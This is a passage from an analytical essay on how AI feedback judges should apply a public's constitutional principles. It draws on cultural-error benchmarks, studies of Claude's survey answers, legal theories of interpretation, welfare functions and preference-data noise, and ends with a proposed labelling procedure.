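A judge may also miss what local people notice. *JuICE* (2026) tests this with 1,050 responses about everyday life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, written in English and the local languages. One story set in Bangladesh puts a character in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. Another uses jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

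Two native speakers and two models marked the errors in each response. Human validators then reviewed the marked passages, and the researchers kept an error only if all of them agreed. This left 7,470 errors.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55 percent of the errors, and 46 percent of the passages it marked were real errors by this standard. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.51 out of 1. No judge found more than 48 percent of the errors that people had originally marked. Judges did worst on errors of connotation and context. These and similar errors made up 46.5 percent of the errors people found, but only 24 percent of those GPT-5.1 found when it marked the responses. Giving the judges definitions and examples of each type of error helped.

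When a model marked a passage as an error, both native speakers had to confirm it, which is a stricter test than the modal standard. If 55 percent of a country would see a passage as wrong, two randomly chosen people from that country would both do so only about 30 percent of the time. Some of the judges' apparent false alarms may therefore be errors that most local readers would recognise. The stricter test can't explain why the judges missed so many errors that both people saw.

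### Whose values a constitution produces

Pourdavood studied whether a written constitution gives a model the values of a particular culture. He tested Claude Sonnet 4 as a survey respondent and adviser, not as a feedback judge. He chose 55 WVS questions on which countries differ most and asked each one five times. Claude gave more than one usable answer to 47 of them, and on 40 of those its usable answers were all the same, even at a temperature of 1.

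The main comparison was with national averages. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked fourteenth (0.77). Comparing Claude's answers with each country's full response distribution gave much the same ranking. On 31 of the 47 questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the 90 countries' averages, which Pourdavood describes as a position that no human population holds.

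That conclusion is too strong because it rests on comparing a single answer with averages. One question asks whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours, with 1 for yes and 2 for no. The highest national average is 1.64, meaning 64 percent of people in that country wouldn't object. Claude answered 2, which is that country's modal answer, yet the study counts Claude as more extreme than every country. The same comparison would make most people look extreme on a two-option question.

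The results on advice are more informative. Pourdavood put the questions to Claude as personal dilemmas and had another copy of Claude rate the position each reply implied. A human coder who checked 40 of the replies almost always came within a point of Claude's rating. When the user mentioned living in one of eleven countries with survey data, the implied position stayed the same in 75 percent of cases. When it changed, it moved towards that country's average 60 percent of the time.

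Pourdavood suggests that the constitution is partly responsible, because principles such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response push a model towards the end of a scale. He can't separate this from the effects of Claude's other training, since the study has no version of Claude trained without the constitution. But principles that use "most" or "least" are a real risk for a feedback judge, because they give a direction without saying how far to go. If 90 percent of a public endorses such a principle but most of them would prefer a moderate response to an extreme one, a judge that follows the wording exactly will choose the extreme one.

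## Choosing the standard for a judge that applies a public's principles

A feedback judge can report what a public thinks of a response or apply a rule that the public has adopted. A survey directly tests how well the judge reports opinion, but it is a weaker test of how well the judge applies the rule, because people can prefer a response that breaks their own rule.

### Reporting opinion and applying a rule

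Suppose a public adopts the principle "Choose the response that shows more respect for religious belief". A user whose father is in hospital asks whether prayer will help him recover. A candid response says that studies haven't shown prayer to speed recovery. A gentle response leaves out the studies and says that many families find comfort in prayer. An atheist might prefer the candid response but agree that the gentle one shows more respect for religious belief. That person would pick the candid response in a survey about which response people prefer, but the gentle one in a survey about which response follows the principle.

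Some principles depend on facts that a vote can't establish. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) found that people's preferences between plans for answering maths and trivia questions didn't accurately predict which plans helped users. A judge applying a principle about helpfulness should therefore choose the plan that helps more, even if most people prefer the other.

No experiment can show what respect requires, so a judge has to interpret the word. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares models with human judges and sets out three accounts of how judges read a rule:

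- For H.L.A. Hart, a rule has a clear centre and uncertain edges. In an uncertain case the judge balances the competing interests, and the decision then guides later cases.
- For Ronald Dworkin, a reading must first fit past decisions. Among the readings that fit, the judge picks the one that shows the law in its best moral light, which involves both the judge's own sense of justice and the views of the community.
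- For Cass Sunstein, judges reason by analogy from earlier cases. People can agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the deeper reasons, which he calls an incompletely theorized agreement.

A survey would have a different role in each account, but a vote on the present case doesn't settle what the rule means in any of them. Dworkin's judge could treat a 60 percent majority as evidence of the community's views and still rule against it. Sunstein's judge would care more about how the public had decided earlier questions like the one about prayer.

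Publicly written principles are especially likely to need interpretation. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, note that vague wording helps legislators agree, because each can read their preferred meaning into it. People who all endorse respect for religious belief may likewise disagree about the prayer question. A court can look at the legislature's records to see what a law was for, but He and colleagues note that Constitutional AI has no comparable record.

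### Making judges read a rule the same way

He and colleagues also measured how much models disagree when applying rules. They rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as requirements ("Your response must ...") and had five open-weight models decide whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

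The researchers tested two remedies and scored disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the judges agree. One remedy keeps the rule unchanged and tells every judge how to read it. The researchers wrote 12 reading strategies based on legal practice, such as keeping narrowly to the text or reading broadly for the purpose, and tried them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement among the five models. With no strategy, entropy was at or near its highest on all five rules. By default, the models usually read a rule broadly, though this varied by rule.

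The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposes new wordings, a second applies each wording under all 12 strategies, and the process favours wordings that reduce disagreement. One version also penalises large changes to the text. The researchers tried this on a rule that a response must "respect the right to freedom of thought, conscience, opinion, expression, assembly, and religion". Under the new wording, a response must not contain anything that violates the right. The rule's entropy fell from 0.317 to 0.051 on 5,000 new conversations.

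This is a large gain in consistency, but it would not help with the prayer question. The rewrite turned a duty to respect a right into a ban on violating it. Few everyday responses violate freedom of religion, so interpreters can easily agree that nearly all of them comply. Neither the candid nor the gentle response breaks the new rule, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Most of the seven people who checked the rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning, but the public that adopted a rule might disagree. He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgments may still not match what the rulemaker intended. If a developer rewrites a public's principle, the public should vote on the new wording.

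### One thousand similar comparisons

Suppose the judge sees 1,000 comparisons like the one about prayer. On each, 60 percent of the country say the gentle response follows the principle better, and 40 percent say the candid one does. Religious people are 30 percent of the country and favour the gentle response by 90 to 10. The other 70 percent must then favour the candid one by about 53 to 47.

| Judge | Output on each comparison | Gentle to candid | Like cases with different verdicts |
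|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority | Gentle | 1,000 to 0 | None |
| Draws a random citizen each time | Gentle or candid | About 600 to 400 | 48% of pairs |
| Reports the share | 0.60 for gentle | 600 to 400 in weight | None |
| Steered to religious people | Gentle | 1,000 to 0 | None |
| Steered to everyone else | Candid | 0 to 1,000 | None |
| Favours responses that cover both views | Neither, if a third response covers both | No winner | None |

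The steered judges in this table give their group's modal answer. The random judge's total would usually fall between 570 and 630.

The random judge and the judge that reports the share have almost the same effect on training, because a preference model learns a 60/40 split from either set of labels. The choice between them matters more when a verdict directly decides something, such as which response a user sees.

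### Consistency and permanent minorities

The majority judge treats like cases alike, and no other fixed verdict would match the views of more people. Its verdicts are also predictable, and predictability is one reason courts follow precedent.

But because the 1,000 questions are alike, the same 40 percent of the country loses every time. If the questions were unrelated, most citizens would be in the majority on some and in the minority on others. A defender of the majority judge can reply that the minority helped to adopt the principle and can campaign for another one that protects them. This reply is convincing if they also agreed that a majority would decide what the principle means, but much weaker if they voted only on the wording.

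The random judge gives every citizen an equal chance of deciding each case, and the minority gets about 400 verdicts. However, two users who ask the same question would often get different treatment only because of the draw. People accept lotteries for things they can't divide, such as the last place at a school, but a judge that can output 0.60 can divide a preference label and doesn't need a lottery.

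A judge that reports the share treats like cases alike and records the minority view. The objection is that somebody else then has to turn a share such as 0.60 into a label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, consider labels that depend on a cutoff. For example, an item might count as toxic if at least a certain share of people would say so. They call the cutoff "a policy determination". Reporting shares seems to have an advantage here, because it makes the choice of cutoff visible, while the majority judge applies a hidden cutoff of one half in every verdict.

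The share still measures opinion. If the public wants the judge to apply a rule, a share of 0.60 indicates how far people disagree about what the rule means, but it can't establish which meaning is right.

### Choosing the group or the window

Steering a judge toward a group makes most sense when the principle is meant to protect that group. Religious people, for example, may be better placed than others to say whether a response respects their beliefs. Similarly, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an online community moderating content might give extra weight to members who face harassment.

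Whoever picks the group can pick the result. In the example, switching from religious people to everyone else reverses all 1,000 verdicts. Picking one religion rather than another might do the same. *Whose Gold?* (2026) measures judges against separate populations of annotators and reports large disagreement between those populations on individual items. The best reply is to let the public name the group when it adopts the principle, before anybody knows which responses will win. Even then, one religious person in ten disagrees with the judge, so steering still leaves the problem of minorities within the group.

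A judge that favours responses covering both views may not have to choose between them. People on both sides might accept a third response saying that studies haven't shown prayer to speed recovery, and that many families find comfort in it. Sorensen and colleagues point to a DeepMind model trained to find consensus statements, which users preferred to statements written by individual people.

To use this judge, evaluators have to decide which views a response must cover. Critics may object that the judge will reward false balance, or that a frightened relative doesn't want a survey of opinions. Evaluators can test the second objection by showing people a response that combines the views and asking whether it follows the principle. This test can't settle the first objection, because false balance can be popular. The combined response is also a third response, and a judge that only ever sees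 two may have to choose between responses that each leave something out.

Harmful views are a problem for all of these judges. Suppose the user says the family is considering stopping the father's treatment and relying on prayer, and 60 percent of the country still prefer the response that leaves out the studies. The majority judge would favour this dangerous response every time, and the judge that reports the share would give it a weight of 0.60.

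The usual answer is a window that excludes such responses, but somebody has to set its limits. Legal systems resolve similar conflicts by ranking their laws, so a constitution overrides an ordinary statute. A public could likewise rank a principle about preventing serious harm above one about respect. The judge would then reject such a response before counting any opinions. This still overrules the people who prefer the response, but it applies a ranking the public chose in advance, which is easier to defend than a decision a developer makes after seeing the results. The alternative is to let the judge weigh justice against the community's views case by case, as Dworkin's judge does, but that would give a model more discretion than most publics probably intend.

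### The jury approach

Every judge so far uses only which response people choose. None uses how strongly they feel. Sorensen and colleagues describe an approach that does:

1. Choose a jury, either a representative sample or one that gives more places to people whom the issue affects.
2. Estimate each juror's utility for each response, a number that measures how good the juror thinks it is. A developer could train a separate reward model for every juror.
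3. Combine the utilities with a welfare function, which turns them into a single score.

For utilities u₁ to uₙ, they suggest this family of welfare functions:

w = (average of uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average. As α rises, low utilities count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off juror matters. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the score there is the nth root of the product of the utilities.

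Suppose the gentle response gives three jurors utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined response gives each of them 0.6.

| Aversion to inequality | Gentle response | Combined response |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| α = 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| α = 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Only the worst-off juror counts | 0.10 | 0.60 |

At α = 2, the score for the gentle response is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or about 0.25. The gentle response has the higher plain average, but the combined one scores higher once α passes about 0.21, which represents only a mild concern for the third juror.

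The result also depends on the make-up of the jury. If 60 percent of jurors gave the gentle response 0.9 and 40 percent gave it 0.1, its average would be 0.58, and the combined response would win even without any aversion to inequality. A majority judge choosing between the gentle and combined responses would still pick the gentle one.

Sorensen and colleagues also mention a version that counts the jurors whose utility is above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined response satisfies all three jurors and the gentle one satisfies two. At 0.7, the gentle response still satisfies two, but the combined one satisfies none.

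The approach has appeal for permanent minorities because a group that loses badly can outweigh a larger group that gains a little. But it needs a lot of data about each juror, and it assumes that one person's 0.6 means the same as another's, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. It also gives low ratings great influence. At α = 2, the gentle response would score 0.54 and still lose if the third juror rated it 0.3 instead of 0.1, but it would score 0.64 and win if that juror rated it 0.4. Jurors who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate, and even honest jurors would need to give much more consistent ratings than many people do.

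### When disagreement is noise

When people disagree because they hold different views, a soft label keeps information about the minority. But if they agree and the recorded disagreement comes from errors, such as clicking the wrong button, the majority's verdict is the better label because a soft label would preserve those errors.

The 37 percent disagreement between raters in the preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used shows how hard it can be to tell. Two very different accounts fit that figure:

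- Everyone agrees on the better response, but each rater picks the wrong one 24.5 percent of the time.
- Nobody makes mistakes, but people split 75.5 to 24.5 on every comparison.

Either way, two raters disagree 2 × 0.755 × 0.245, or 37 percent, of the time. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two accounts. They would contradict their earlier answers 37 percent of the time if the disagreement is all error, and never if it is all opinion.

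Slocum and colleagues suspect that much of the disagreement is noise, which would justify giving the majority some extra weight, but noise may not explain all of it. Bai, Jones and colleagues, who built the dataset, mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so some raters may have disagreed because they understood the words differently (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted disagreements in human preference data into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as vague tasks or the style of the responses (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024).

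Better instructions don't remove all disagreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which researchers gave raters detailed guidance and kept in close contact with them. The researchers and raters agreed 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time, so even the people who set the criteria may apply them differently.

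Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether recorded answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions that they didn't really hold. They distinguish four kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Typical sign | What to do with it |
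|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no real view | Ratings swing widely on content that gives no basis for a view | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | Ratings change with wording or context | Improve the question and use the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the task went wrong | The rating suggests that the person misread the task | Fix the task or screen raters |
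| Genuine preference | Ratings stay stable across time and wording | Train on it, and represent disagreement |

The researchers looked for contradictions in two datasets. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 contradictions about identical content, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. This classification covers only inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show that most of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes.

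In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing, 16.7 percent of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

This shows that a decision about data quality can change what counts as the public's view. It is weaker evidence that filtering makes the verdicts more accurate. The more consistent raters also rated harm about 13 points higher on average, and the scale could explain part of this, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove people with moderate or permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody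 yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Consistency checks also miss people whose reading of a question differs from other people's but never changes. This could easily explain the split over prayer, since some people may think that respecting belief means not contradicting it, and others that it means being honest with believers. Ghafouri and colleagues would treat different readings of a criterion as a fault in the question, while He and colleagues would treat them as ambiguity in the rule. Either may be right if the word "respect" is merely unclear. But people who understand the question can still disagree about what respect requires, and more precise wording would then settle the dispute in one side's favour.

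### What a forced choice hides

Guerdan and colleagues add another source of apparent disagreement. When people think that both answers are reasonable but have to pick one, their picks can look like opposing opinions. The researchers separate the three sources with a formula:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of people who hold each set of acceptable answers, E describes their mistakes, F describes how they choose when they accept more than one answer, and O is the split of answers the survey records. The formula assumes that mistakes and choices follow the same pattern for everyone.

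Suppose nobody makes mistakes, and people who accept both responses to the prayer question pick one at random. Two very different countries would then give the same survey result:

| | Accept only gentle | Accept only candid | Accept both | Recorded split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided country | 60% | 40% | 0% | 60/40 |
| Relaxed country | 30% | 10% | 60% | 60/40 |

In the relaxed country, 90 percent of people accept the gentle response and 70 percent accept the candid one. Only 10 percent would reject a majority judge's verdicts, so the complaint about permanent minorities mostly doesn't apply. In the divided country, 40 percent would reject its verdicts. A judge that matches the 60/40 split exactly would treat both countries the same.

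The remedy is to let people mark every answer they find reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge that the usual method rated best performed 34 percent worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed several reasonable answers. The meaning of a potentially toxic comment often depends on context, so the gap may be smaller for other principles.

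### A procedure

A developer could combine these ideas as follows:

1. Have the public decide test cases when it adopts the principles. Each participant would judge some pairs of responses, such as the two about prayer, and briefly explain why. The decisions would serve as precedents, and the explanations as a record of what people meant. If people divide on nearly every case, they should try to clarify the principle before anyone trains a model on it.
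2. Ask people separately which responses follow the principle and which one they would rather receive. On the question about the principle, let them mark both or neither.
3. Ask about one principle at a time. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety, but only 61.65 percent when they gave a single overall preference.
4. Repeat some comparisons with the same people a few weeks later, changing the wording and the order of the responses. Use the results to estimate error, and report the public's verdicts both with and without the least consistent people.
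5. Have the judge give a verdict and its reading of the principle, and separately estimate the share of the public that would accept each response. It should also be able to answer that the principle doesn't apply.
6. Check the verdicts against test cases that the judge hasn't seen, and the estimated shares against new respondents, both nationally and in the main groups.

In the last step, distributional matching is the right test for the estimated shares, and modal matching is a reasonable test for the verdicts on cases where most people read the principle the same way. On other cases, a mismatch is weak evidence that the judge is wrong, and a person should review its reading of the principle.

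The developer also shouldn't estimate the shares from how often the judge's answer changes between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's own most frequent score. Like disagreement between models, that variation is weak evidence of how the public is divided.

Somebody still has to decide how to turn shares into training labels. If the gentle response has a share of 0.60, a cutoff of one half gives it a hard label, a cutoff of two thirds gives no winner, and a soft label keeps the 0.60. If 40 percent of people call a response disrespectful, a cutoff of 0.5 allows it and a cutoff of 0.3 blocks it. The survey data can't determine which cutoff is right, or which value of α is right in the welfare function.

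A developer that sets these numbers on its own can change the outcome without changing the public's principles or answers. The people who adopted the principles, or a body accountable to them, should therefore choose the rule for converting shares into labels. They should choose it before they see which responses it favours, publish it, and give people a way to challenge the results. They could reasonably set different rules for different principles, with a lower cutoff for serious harm than for tone.

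The developer is responsible for making the training carry out that choice. If the public wants the finished model to give the gentle response 60 percent of the time, the developer also has to change the training method, because standard training would push the model above 60 percent even if the labels were accurate.
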